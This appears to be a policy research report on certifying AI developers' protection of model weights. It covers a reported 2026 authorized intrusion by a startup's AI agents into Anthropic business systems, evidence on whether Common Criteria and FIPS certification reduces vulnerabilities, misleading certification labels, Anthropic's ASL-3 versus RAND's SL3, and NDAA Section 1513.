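The case for an enclave depends on weights being files. A developer can list the copies, move them to guarded servers and limit what leaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. A training method can exist at once in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories. A thief could get it by stealing a file or in casual conversation with a researcher.

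A certificate for insights would therefore have to cover much more of the company. The fourth of the five insight levels that the RAND researchers propose includes travel rules, reviews of employees' social media posts and soundproofed rooms, and few of these measures fit inside a boundary around a server cluster.

The researchers allow a company to aim for different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. They still treat the two as linked, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. Protecting the insights therefore requires adequate protection for the weights first, but the weights can be protected without protecting the insights. This supports a separate certificate for weights, provided that its label makes clear that the company's research secrets are not included,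 so that customers don't mistake "level 4" for a grade for the whole company.

### Would the October 2026 Anthropic intrusion count?

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents entered through third-party business software, under a program that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

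Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that they reached some business contacts and basic user account records. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, as Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos de* (2026) also reports.

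Each side has an interest in its version. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so a dramatic break-in is good advertising. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the national security implications and of not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but that every company faces risk from connected applications.

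The intrusion would not affect a product certificate for the servers or encryption modules that protect the weights. It would clearly count against a company certificate, because supplier management is part of running a secure company, but it might not be enough to revoke the certificate, since the company detected some of the activity and closed the routes. It is harder to decide whether the intrusion would count against an enclave certificate.

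The best argument against counting a break-in that doesn't reach the weights comes from RAND's security levels. An SL3 developer has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, so if an intruder gets into the sales software but can't get to the weights, the SL3 system has worked as intended. If every break-in at a supplier counted, almost no large company could keep a certificate, and developers would have a reason to discourage outside testing. It would also punish a company for separating its weights from its ordinary business systems, which the certificate should encourage.

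However, Cathedral's failure to reach the weights is weak evidence that it couldn't have. By its own account it was limiting its access, while a criminal group would have kept going. RAND assumes an OC3 attacker has several months, and Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an unnamed Trump administration official as saying that if a new startup could do this, Chinese attackers might not be far behind. Salary records could help a spy choose which employee to bribe, and Slack messages could reveal who administers the weights or contain a password.

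Under the CMMC categories, which are a reasonable guide here, sales software with no connection to the enclave would be out of scope, so a break-in there wouldn't count. An IT system that could reset an administrator's password or change who may log in to the weight servers would be a security protection asset, and a break-in there would count even if nobody touched the weights. The published accounts don't identify the IT systems that Cathedral reached or the software it exploited, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

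A certification body could check a developer's boundary by requiring the developer to report any serious intrusion, inside or outside it, and having an assessor trace which accounts and passwords the intruder could have used next. If none led to the weights, the certificate would stand, with better evidence behind it. If any did, the boundary was drawn in the wrong place, and the developer would need a new assessment even if no weights had been stolen.

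## Do certified products resist attack better?

Certified products may resist attack better, but the evidence is weak. Common Criteria products with higher assurance levels tend to have somewhat less severe known vulnerabilities, but not fewer of them, and evaluators have missed serious flaws for years in products certified at the highest levels. The evidence on FIPS 140 consists mostly of individual cases, and CMMC is too new to have produced much evidence.

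### Why it is hard to measure

A clean experiment would be to certify a random half of a group of similar products and count successful attacks on each half. In practice, vendors choose whether to apply. A company with a good security team may be more likely to seek a certificate and to write careful code, so its products could resist attack better even if the evaluation did nothing to improve them.

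Greater scrutiny, on the other hand, raises the number of known vulnerabilities in certified products. Governments and banks buy many of these products, so they attract more skilled attackers and more researchers who publish flaws. A product with 20 known vulnerabilities may be less secure than one with two, or more people may have examined it.

Public vulnerability records are also hard to match to certificates. The US National Vulnerability Database identifies affected products by vendor, name and version, while a Common Criteria certificate has a free-form title and no link to the database. Even a correct match can mislead, because the flaw may be in a part of the product that the laboratory never examined.

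### What the sec-certs project found

The largest attempt to overcome these problems is *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), from Masaryk University. The researchers collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software looked for database entries with the same vendor and version number, then scored how closely the product names matched. Two of the researchers checked 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89 percent of the proposed matches were correct.

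The software found a matching product entry for 684 certificates and at least one known vulnerability for 362, about 7 percent of the total. The other 93 percent may have flaws too, because many products have no entry in the database and the researchers set their matching rules to avoid false matches, even though this meant missing some real ones.

About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. In each case, the laboratory may have missed the flaw, the vendor may have repaired it in the certified version, or it may have been outside the evaluated part of the product. The certificates rarely contain enough detail to tell which.

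The researchers then tested whether products with stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A negative number means that products with stricter requirements tended to do better.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
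|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing by the laboratory | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Scope of configuration management (how much of the product the developer tracks) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities is too small to distinguish from zero. Several other requirements correlate detectably with the number, but a correlation of −0.08 is too weak to help a buyer choose a product. EAL is more strongly related to severity, but it still accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in severity rankings.

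Products certified with flaw remediation, a common addition indicated by the plus in "EAL4+", tend to have slightly more published vulnerabilities. This may be because vendors with good procedures for handling flaws publish more of them.

The severity result may have causes other than better evaluation. A simple device is easier to certify at a high assurance level than an operating system, and less can go badly wrong with it. The correlations don't separate the effect of evaluation from that of simplicity. They also rest on a small share of the sample, because average severity can be calculated only for products with a known vulnerability.

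More importantly, the study compares certified products with one another, so it can't show whether they are safer than uncertified ones. Its closest comparison is of the kinds of programming mistakes involved, which were similar to those in open-source software. The study also leaves out smart cards, the products that most often face the strictest vulnerability analysis, because their makers seldom use the public database. The researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities for smart cards, which affected 23 certificates.

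Later work from the same group has focused on how certified products depend on each other, as when a passport uses a certified chip. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, traced references among 5,394 certificates, and Janovský, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products*, extended the analysis to almost 6,000. The group was still demonstrating its tools in March 2026, according to slides from CRoCS (2026), the university's cryptography research center.

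### Five failures and their causes

Individual failures give a better idea of what goes wrong. The table lists five prominent ones with the main cause of each.

| Failure | Certificate or approval | How long the flaw lasted | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted USB drives (2010) | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | Unclear | The flaw was outside the certified module |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (2013) | NIST-approved algorithm | About seven years after approval | The flaw was in the standard |
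| ROCA (2017) | Common Criteria EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | At least five years | Evaluators missed a flaw inside the scope |
| YubiKey FIPS (2019) | FIPS 140-2 | Unclear, but repaired about six weeks after discovery | A required self-test introduced the flaw |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Common Criteria with AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 | About 14 years | Evaluators missed a flaw inside the scope |

### Flaws that evaluators missed

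The ROCA vulnerability affected chips from the German manufacturer Infineon that generate RSA keys, which are commonly used for encryption and digital signatures. An RSA key is made from two large secret prime numbers, whose product is public. If the primes are chosen randomly and the key is long enough, it is impractical to work them out from the product.

Infineon's library found primes quickly on a small chip by using a shortcut that Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* calls "Fast Prime". The primes all shared a pattern, which left an attacker with far fewer possibilities to try. CRoCS's *Public disclosure* puts the worst-case cost of recovering a private key on rented computers at $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the device.

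The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. They discovered the pattern by running statistical tests on many keys from smart cards, without taking a chip apart. The evaluators had much more information about the design than the researchers did. But exploiting a pattern is harder than noticing it, and this attack required a new extension of a specialized mathematical technique.

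Patel (2026), in *SoK*, drawing partly on experience as an evaluator, treats ROCA as an example of the limits of vulnerability analysis. Evaluators can follow a search procedure, but none guarantees that they will find an unknown flaw. This is true, but it doesn't fully excuse the miss. Outsiders found the pattern by examining the chip's output, so requiring laboratories to do the same might have exposed it years earlier.

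The scoring rules may also have encouraged vendors to keep their designs secret, because secrecy can make it easier to pass. But secrecy keeps outside experts from checking the designs.

Because many products used the same library, one mistake affected a large number of certificates. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to them. These links were hard to trace in 2017. An Austrian company's warning reached EU governments that June, but it didn't name Infineon, only a company that used its chips. The Estonian government learned only in September that its national identity cards were affected, shortly before an election in which citizens could use them to vote online.

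EUCLEAK was another flaw in Infineon's library, affecting a different kind of digital signature. For each signature, the chip chooses a secret random number and performs a calculation on it. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the calculation's timing depended on the number. An attacker who opened a device could use a probe to record the chip's electromagnetic signals for a few minutes, recover the private key within about a day and make a working copy of the device.

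The library tried to defend against this by multiplying the secret number by a random 32-bit value to disguise it, but a computer can search all of the about 4.3 billion possible values. Infineon's fix uses a much larger value.

The vulnerable code went through about 80 evaluations. These probably involved fewer than 80 independent searches, because a laboratory can reuse earlier results for parts that haven't changed. Specialists also thought the method of calculation was safe. Roche quotes this view from a 2020 paper and knew of no earlier attack of this kind.

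Roche started the project in 2022, abandoned it in 2023 and succeeded only in March 2024. Under the general Common Criteria scoring table, an expert attack that takes more than six months scores at least 25, which is too high for the attack to fail a product at any grade. Smart cards have separate scoring rules, and Roche's project included long breaks, so the table can't show whether the chips deserved their certificates. Still, evaluators could have followed the rules and certified a chip that one researcher later broke.

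Repairs have been uneven. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI, Germany's information security agency, issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software. A later talk, also titled *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), lists repaired library versions for every affected chip family except the oldest. But a BSI certificate for one Infineon chip, issued at EAL6+ and valid until July 2030, lists three library versions that Roche considers affected alongside a repaired one. The chip's instructions may restrict use of the older versions, but a buyer would still have to find out which version a product contains.

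Evaluators can also miss manufacturing defects. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) recovered 184 private keys from more than two million in Taiwan's citizen database. The keys came from government-issued smart cards whose makers advertised FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certification. CRoCS attributes the problem to a defect in some of the cards. A laboratory that tests a few good samples can't detect a defect in cards made later.

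Patel describes more ordinary reasons why evaluators miss flaws. Laboratories can easily test how a network device responds to incoming connections, because they control the computer at the other end. It is harder to make the device start a connection in the way a test requires, so outgoing connections tend to get less testing. Evaluators search public databases for flaws in the components they know about, so they won't find a published flaw in a library the vendor didn't mention. The certificate is the same whether a requirement was tested a lot or very little.

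### Flaws outside the scope

In early 2010, the German security firm SySS announced that it could open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives used strong encryption and had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 validation. But a program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive an unlocking message. This message was the same for every password, so an attacker could send it without knowing the right one.

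NIST responded that the fault appeared to be in the program that authorized decryption, not in the module it had certified. NIST's reading of the certificate was reasonable, but it didn't help customers who had bought the drives to protect their files if a drive was lost. Even the most thorough examination of the encryption would not have found the flaw, because the attacker didn't need to break the encryption.

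Common Criteria has similar cases. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers couldn't connect anything to its local network. They also examined 25 updates to certified products that had known vulnerabilities. In several, the vendor argued that the vulnerability was outside the evaluated part of the product, but its reasoning was in a confidential report. In another, the vulnerable feature apparently stayed in the product, with new instructions to keep it switched off.

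A flaw can also arise when one certified product is built into another, even if the component does what its certificate claims. The Athena IDProtect smart card used a separately certified cryptographic toolbox with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. The toolbox's public Security Target stated that the fast functions had no protection against certain measurements of the chip's power use. The card probably used the fast ones by mistake, which let researchers recover its keys in a 2019 attack called Minerva.

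### A flaw in the standard

Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006. It used two fixed values published in the standard. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose those values could have kept a secret that made the generator's future output predictable. Someone with that secret could have worked out the keys of anyone who relied on the generator.

In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had deliberately put this weakness into the standard. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it.

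More careful laboratory testing could not have solved this problem, because a module that correctly implements a weak design still passes. Certification also discouraged a partial remedy, which was for developers to generate their own values. The standard allowed this, but OpenSSL's developers learned that FIPS validation required the published ones. A higher FIPS level would not have helped, because modules at all four levels can use the same approved algorithms.

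Public criticism partly worked, since outside researchers identified the danger about a year after approval. But NIST took another six years to advise against the generator, and products could still include it during that time.

### A flaw introduced by compliance

YubiKeys are small devices that people plug into a computer to prove their identity. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) describes a flaw that existed only in the company's FIPS series. The standard required the FIPS versions to test themselves each time they powered up. These tests left predictable data in the memory that supplied random values, so the first operations after power-up used partly predictable numbers.

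For some digital signatures made by the certified YubiKey, up to 80 of the 256 bits in the secret random number were fixed. An attacker who collected several of these signatures might have been able to reconstruct the private key. The ordinary YubiKey didn't have this problem, so in this respect the certified product was less secure than the uncertified one.

Yubico left test data in memory, which the standard didn't require, so this was also an ordinary programming mistake that the laboratory failed to notice. But Yubico would not have made this mistake without the additional test. Yubico found the flaw itself in March 2019 and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

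The repaired version needed its own certification, which was still pending when the advisory came out in June. By then, the affected versions had lost theirs.

Only the flaws that evaluators missed inside the scope clearly justify more testing at the same boundary. The USB drives needed a wider boundary, Dual_EC_DRBG needed a better standard, and the YubiKey needed a check for side effects of the required security features. These five cases can't show which cause is most common, because they became famous for being unusual. Patel traces seven of nine types of evaluation failure to decisions that vendors control, but those types include delays and poor paperwork, and Patel doesn't say how often each occurs.

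### The case for certification

The public learns about the failures of certified products but not about most of the flaws that laboratories catch, because vendors can fix those before the certificate is issued.

There is some evidence that certification testing often finds security flaws. In the early 2000s, NIST reported that laboratories had found them in about half of the first 164 cryptographic modules they tested. It is less clear how many of those flaws an attacker could have used, or how many the vendor would have found anyway.

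Patel describes how evaluators send a product an invalid digital certificate to check that the product rejects it. Some products accept it, which could let an attacker impersonate a trusted server. Finding this mistake before customers install the product is valuable even if the laboratory misses something more obscure.

Smart cards are probably the best example of certified products getting better at resisting attack. In the late 1990s, researchers showed they could extract keys from ordinary cards by measuring power consumption. Manufacturers added defenses, and European laboratories now test cards against a shared set of attacks, which they update as new ones appear. To get a new high-level certificate, a manufacturer therefore has to defend against attacks that didn't exist when it designed its previous card.

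This history doesn't prove that certification caused the improvement, because banks and pay-television companies lost money to card fraud and would have wanted stronger cards anyway. But unlike a document review, repeated testing against real attacks gives manufacturers a specific target.

EUCLEAK was a failure, but it offers some support for this view, since a product with a serious flaw can still stop most of the attacks its owner is likely to face. The attack required physical access, expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill. Roche still considered it safer to sign in with an affected YubiKey than without one, because these devices mainly protect against phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into giving up a password.

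ROCA is harder to defend, because an attacker could exploit it from anywhere with only a public key, and because generating keys that nobody can guess is one of the most basic things a security chip does. Strict evaluation may have made smart cards much harder to attack physically without making their mathematics equally reliable.

### Does CMMC certification reduce breaches?

Any study would have had difficulty linking CMMC certification to fewer breaches so far. The program rule took effect only in December 2024, and few companies had a C3PAO certificate by the end of March 2026. Many breaches take months to discover, so even a company that was certified early has a short record. The DIBCAC assessments found many missing security measures, but they don't show how many breaches those measures would have prevented.

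The Defense Department has much of the data for a proper study, because it receives contractors' incident reports as well as their assessment results. It could compare similar companies with and without certificates. If 10 percent of uncertified companies and 5 percent of certified ones suffered a serious breach each year, the study would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, certified companies might be better at noticing breaches, which would make certification look less effective than it was.

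A comparable study could not work for AI model weights, because a handful of developers is far too small a sample to show a difference, even if certification halved the risk of theft.

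## How do sellers use certification labels, and how do buyers read them?

Sellers shorten certificates to a few words, such as "EAL4+" or "FIPS compliant", and buyers can easily take those words as a verdict on the whole product. Some labels have no certificate behind them. A seal that is cheap and easy to get can attract the sellers who least deserve it. AI developers' own security labels are easy to misread in similar ways.

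### What a short label leaves out

A product certificate applies to one version, in one configuration, under stated assumptions and from a particular date. The label usually gives only the scheme's name and perhaps a level. A brochure that described Windows 2000 as "EAL4" without mentioning its Security Target would have been accurate, but readers wouldn't have learned that the certificate assumed cooperative users.

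A vendor can describe a module as "FIPS 140-3 validated" without mentioning conditions on its certificate that could change a buyer's mind. On some certificates, NIST forbids the use of certain protocols, which can include TLS, in the module's approved mode. TLS protects most web traffic, so a company that bought such a module for its website might have to run it outside that mode. Another condition applies to modules that let any operator use their security functions once someone has unlocked them. The owner of such a module has to keep untrusted people away from it.

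Vendors can also keep using a label after buyers should have stopped relying on it. NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* allows vendors to advertise a validation that is either active or historical, as long as they give the certificate number. A vendor can therefore still print "FIPS 140-2 validated" on its packaging, even though all FIPS 140-2 certificates are now historical. Buyers won't learn this from the packaging alone, but they can by looking up the certificate number.

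### "Compliant", "inside" and "certified"

NIST uses "FIPS compliant" for a product that the vendor believes meets the requirements but that hasn't gone through validation. "FIPS 140-3 Inside" means that a product contains a validated module. The product itself has no certificate, and NIST offers no assurance that it uses the module correctly. A messaging app could contain a validated library and still encrypt its backups with untested code.

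Sellers don't always follow these definitions. *Understanding FIPS Validated vs. FIPS Compliant* (Gervis, 2023), a post for the module vendor SafeLogic, uses "compliant" for products that rely on a module another company has certified. NIST would call these products "inside". On a data sheet, "compliant" could therefore mean that the product uses a tested module or only that the vendor believes its own code meets the standard. NIST adds to the confusion because its FAQ allows vendors of "compliant" products to use the "Inside" phrase, while its logo rules reserve that phrase for products with a validated module.

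Corsec's *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3* says vendors often advertise a product based on a validated module embedded in it. Corsec helps vendors get certified, so it benefits when buyers care whether the product itself is validated, but its account of the rules matches NIST's.

NIST recommends that buyers ask vendors for a signed letter giving the certificate number and stating that the validated module provides all the cryptography in the product. Buyers can then compare the version and operating environment with the public record. The word "all" matters most because it rules out products that use the validated module for only some of their cryptography, such as a messaging app that encrypts its backups with untested code.

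"CMMC certified" is the wrong label for a software tool. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the program applies only to contractors' own unclassified systems that handle the relevant government information. A software company might earn a CMMC certificate for its office network, but buyers would learn very little from it about the software the company sells.

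A more common sales pitch is that a product meets most of the requirements. Virtru's *There's No Silver Bullet for CMMC* advises caution about vendors that claim to solve 100 or more of the 110 requirements for Level 2. Virtru sells security software too, but the warning is sound. Even if the claim were true, the ten remaining requirements could be worth five points each, leaving the customer with a score of 60 when conditional status requires at least 88. Software also can't escort visitors around a factory or decide who should have an account. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to defense contractors, tells them that "CMMC compliance cannot be inherited" from a provider.

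Some companies offered CMMC certificates before anyone could issue them. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, warned contractors about this in March 2020, before the department had settled the requirements for assessors (*Under Secretary of Defense Ellen Lord statement on misleading cybersecurity certification information*).

A CMMC claim is also harder to check than a FIPS one. Anyone can search the list of validated modules, but the U.S. Department of War doesn't publish a list of companies with CMMC certificates. Its contracting officers can look up a bidder's status and confirm that it covers the systems the bidder will use. A large contractor checking a supplier has to rely on what the supplier chooses to share, such as a printout from the government database.

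False claims about standards can be expensive when the government is the customer. The law firm Shumaker reports that Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, settled for $9.8 million. The government alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities for seven years and had falsely claimed to comply with NIST and ISO standards.

### The payment terminal without a certificate

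In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) give the full account of the Ingenico i3300, the British payment terminal that could be tapped with a paperclip. They also examined another widely used model, the Dione Xtreme, and bought both online for less than $20 each. Visa had approved both models. APACS, the banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico and described it as "Common Criteria Evaluated".

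British bank cards at the time exchanged card details and the customer's PIN with the terminal without encryption. A criminal who recorded that exchange could make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash, mostly abroad. The tamper defenses in both terminals mainly protected the banks' secrets, and the researchers recorded the exchange with simple tools without setting off an alarm. They repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC, with the consent of the owner and of the journalist whose card they used.

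A terminal could pass Visa's evaluation in several ways, for example if defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 or if planting a device to steal PINs took more than ten hours. The Protection Profile that APACS used required a terminal to detect such a device or respond to it automatically. The researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of Visa's alternatives and that the Ingenico also failed the Protection Profile.

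In November 2007 they sent their findings to the companies and authorities involved and asked to see the evaluation reports. APACS refused to release its report and said it knew of no credible evaluation method that made reports public. The British agency GCHQ replied that certified products had to have public reports.

Both could say this because the terminal had skipped government certification and GCHQ did not know about it. GCHQ would object to a product being falsely called "certified", but it accepted "evaluated" for any product. Few shoppers or shopkeepers could have known the difference, and even the official website listed certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products". Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson asked in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* what the terminal's Common Criteria approval meant and answered, "Not very much."

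This mattered to cardholders because banks often blamed them for fraud. If a bank believed its terminals were secure, it could conclude that a customer who reported a mysterious withdrawal had been careless or was lying. One of the researchers had seen banking experts rely on a terminal's "certified" status when testifying in court.

APACS replied that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals had been compromised. It may have been right that such attacks were rare, although the researchers knew of two court cases in which defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. But a low rate of fraud wouldn't show that the terminal met its Protection Profile.

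Drimer and colleagues doubted that any small, cheap terminal could fully protect an unencrypted exchange, so an honest laboratory might have had to fail every model. The banks could have issued cards that encrypted the PIN, but they chose simpler ones, which the researchers estimated saved about $1 on each of 70 million accounts.

The researchers proposed registering "Common Criteria" as a trademark and acting against anyone who used it without full certification. They also wanted certification bodies to pay outsiders for each flaw found in a product the public has to rely on, with $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. Independent experts would then have a reason to look for flaws, and certification bodies would lose money by licensing careless laboratories. But a body that had to pay for every flaw would also have a reason to dispute what counts as one.

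### Why weak sellers want a cheap seal

When buyers can't judge quality, a seal is worth most to sellers whose reputation wouldn't win customers on its own. If the seal is cheap and easy to get, those sellers have the strongest reason to apply. Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof described the underlying problem in a 1970 paper about used cars, where sellers know much more about hidden defects than buyers do.

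Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived the condition under which a seal should make a rational buyer more confident:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A seal is evidence that a supplier is secure only if secure suppliers are more likely to have it than insecure ones. Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers are secure. If all 100 apply and a strict assessor passes 72 of the secure suppliers and two of the insecure ones, 97 percent of the suppliers with a seal are secure. Now suppose a lax assessor passes everyone who applies, and all 20 insecure suppliers apply but only 24 of the secure ones do. Only 55 percent of the suppliers with a seal are then secure, so a buyer would do better to pick at random from all 100, of which 80 percent are secure.

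Edelman found something similar among websites. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. To judge the sites independently, Edelman compared about half a million popular ones using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he was on. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

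| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The association held when Edelman controlled for popularity, and when the comparison included only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

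However, TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor measured different things. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and its rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send. Someone who gave an email address to Maxmoolah, a certified site, received 485 emails a week. Edelman argued that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. If so, the seal misled them even when TRUSTe applied its own rules correctly, much as an EAL can mislead a buyer who never sees the Security Target.

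TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures suggest that the process improved some sites, but they don't show that certified sites were better than uncertified ones. Enforcement after certification was also weak. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change.

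The Better Business Bureau issued the BBBOnLine seal, examining applicants more closely and requiring them to join a local chapter. Sites with the seal were untrustworthy less often than average, but the comparison included only three untrustworthy BBBOnLine sites, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with the seal appeared to do worse, but that difference was not significant either. These figures are therefore only weak evidence that stricter checks made a seal more informative. Strictness also had drawbacks, as the program had a backlog and later closed to new applicants.

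Buyers should eventually learn to ignore a misleading seal. Edelman suggested that TRUSTe's seal survived because some people learn slowly or not at all, and because its first members were respectable companies whose reputation helped later ones. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main result, because Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behavior.

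There is some evidence that buyers respond to seals. Edelman cites research finding that merchants on price comparison sites could charge more without losing customers if they had a seal.

A handful of famous AI developers is a very different market from half a million websites, and a regulator could avoid much of the selection problem by requiring every developer to be assessed. But Edelman's condition also applies to labels that developers give themselves. A careless developer can call its weights "highly secure" as easily as a careful one can, so the claim alone should barely change anyone's opinion.

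### ASL-3 is not SL3

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced in May 2025 that the company was moving beyond the ASL-2 protections it had used for all earlier models.

| | Anthropic's ASL-3 | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Protection against theft of the weights and against dangerous misuse of the model | Protection against theft of the weights |
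| When it applies | When a model reaches a capability threshold, or Anthropic can't yet rule that out | Whenever a developer chooses to aim for it |
| Attackers it should stop | Attackers not backed by a state, with changing rules about insiders | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders with real access |
| Who decides whether a developer meets it | Anthropic | Nobody officially, because RAND has no certification procedure |

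Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 overlap. To meet the security part of ASL-3, Anthropic has to determine that it is "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". RAND expects SL3 to stop criminal groups and industrial spies, both of which are non-state attackers.

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 differ most over insiders. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders", such as people with lasting access to systems that process the weights, from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop some of those people. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a later version of the policy requires protection against insiders. An early version had called for some defense against states. Because the meaning of "ASL-3" has changed over time, a reader needs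 to know which version of the policy a claim refers to.

The label can also mislead people about the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 while it was still evaluating whether the model needed those protections. "An ASL-3 model" could therefore be one that Anthropic had found to be dangerous or one that it was protecting as a precaution.

Anthropic has operated under ASL-3 since May 2025, while press reports in December 2026 cited assessments that placed it at or just below RAND's level 3 (SL3). Both claims can be true because a developer can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3, but a reader who confuses the two scales might think they conflict. According to Zvi, Anthropic's policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, which is not a claim that Anthropic has reached it.

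Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends a RAND security level for each of several dangerous capabilities. "SL3" in that document is therefore a target for certain future models, not a description of Google's current security.

OpenAI's 2025 framework uses "High" and "Critical" to describe a model's capabilities and requires matching safeguards, including security controls. "High" is also a Common Criteria attack potential, an EU certification grade and a FedRAMP baseline. None of these can be converted into OpenAI's "High" or one of RAND's levels, so a customer who wants to know which attackers OpenAI can stop would have to ask the company.

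## What has been enacted or proposed for certifying AI developers' security?

By early December 2026, neither the US nor the EU had enacted a scheme that certifies AI developers against graded levels of weight security. The closest US law requires the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys, including their model weights, and to base them on CMMC and similar frameworks where feasible. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models but doesn't set graded levels. The other efforts are pending bills, voluntary commitments, a draft standard and research proposals.

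### An order to extend CMMC

The order is in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual law that authorizes defense programs. It covers any AI system the department acquires and the components behind it, including model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used. It applies to companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such AI. That could include a cloud provider that stores a developer's weights, but not a developer that doesn't work with the department.

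The department must, "to the maximum extent feasible", build the framework as an extension of its existing ones, including CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm analysis, describes this as a direction to incorporate the framework into CMMC, but the qualifier gives the department some room to build it elsewhere.

Extending CMMC to model weights would require a new rule about scope. CMMC protects government information on contractors' systems, whereas a commercial model's weights usually belong to the developer and need not contain any government information. A developer could therefore have a CMMC certificate that covers the network holding its contract documents but not the servers holding its weights. Section 1513 avoids this problem by including the weights in the framework's scope.

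The law requires security proportional to the risk from theft or tampering. Its strictest requirements must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, which handle classified information or support intelligence and military operations. That is well above CMMC Level 3, which protects unclassified information. The top tier might be close to SL4 or SL5, but the law doesn't set the number of tiers or specify what kind of attacker each one must withstand.

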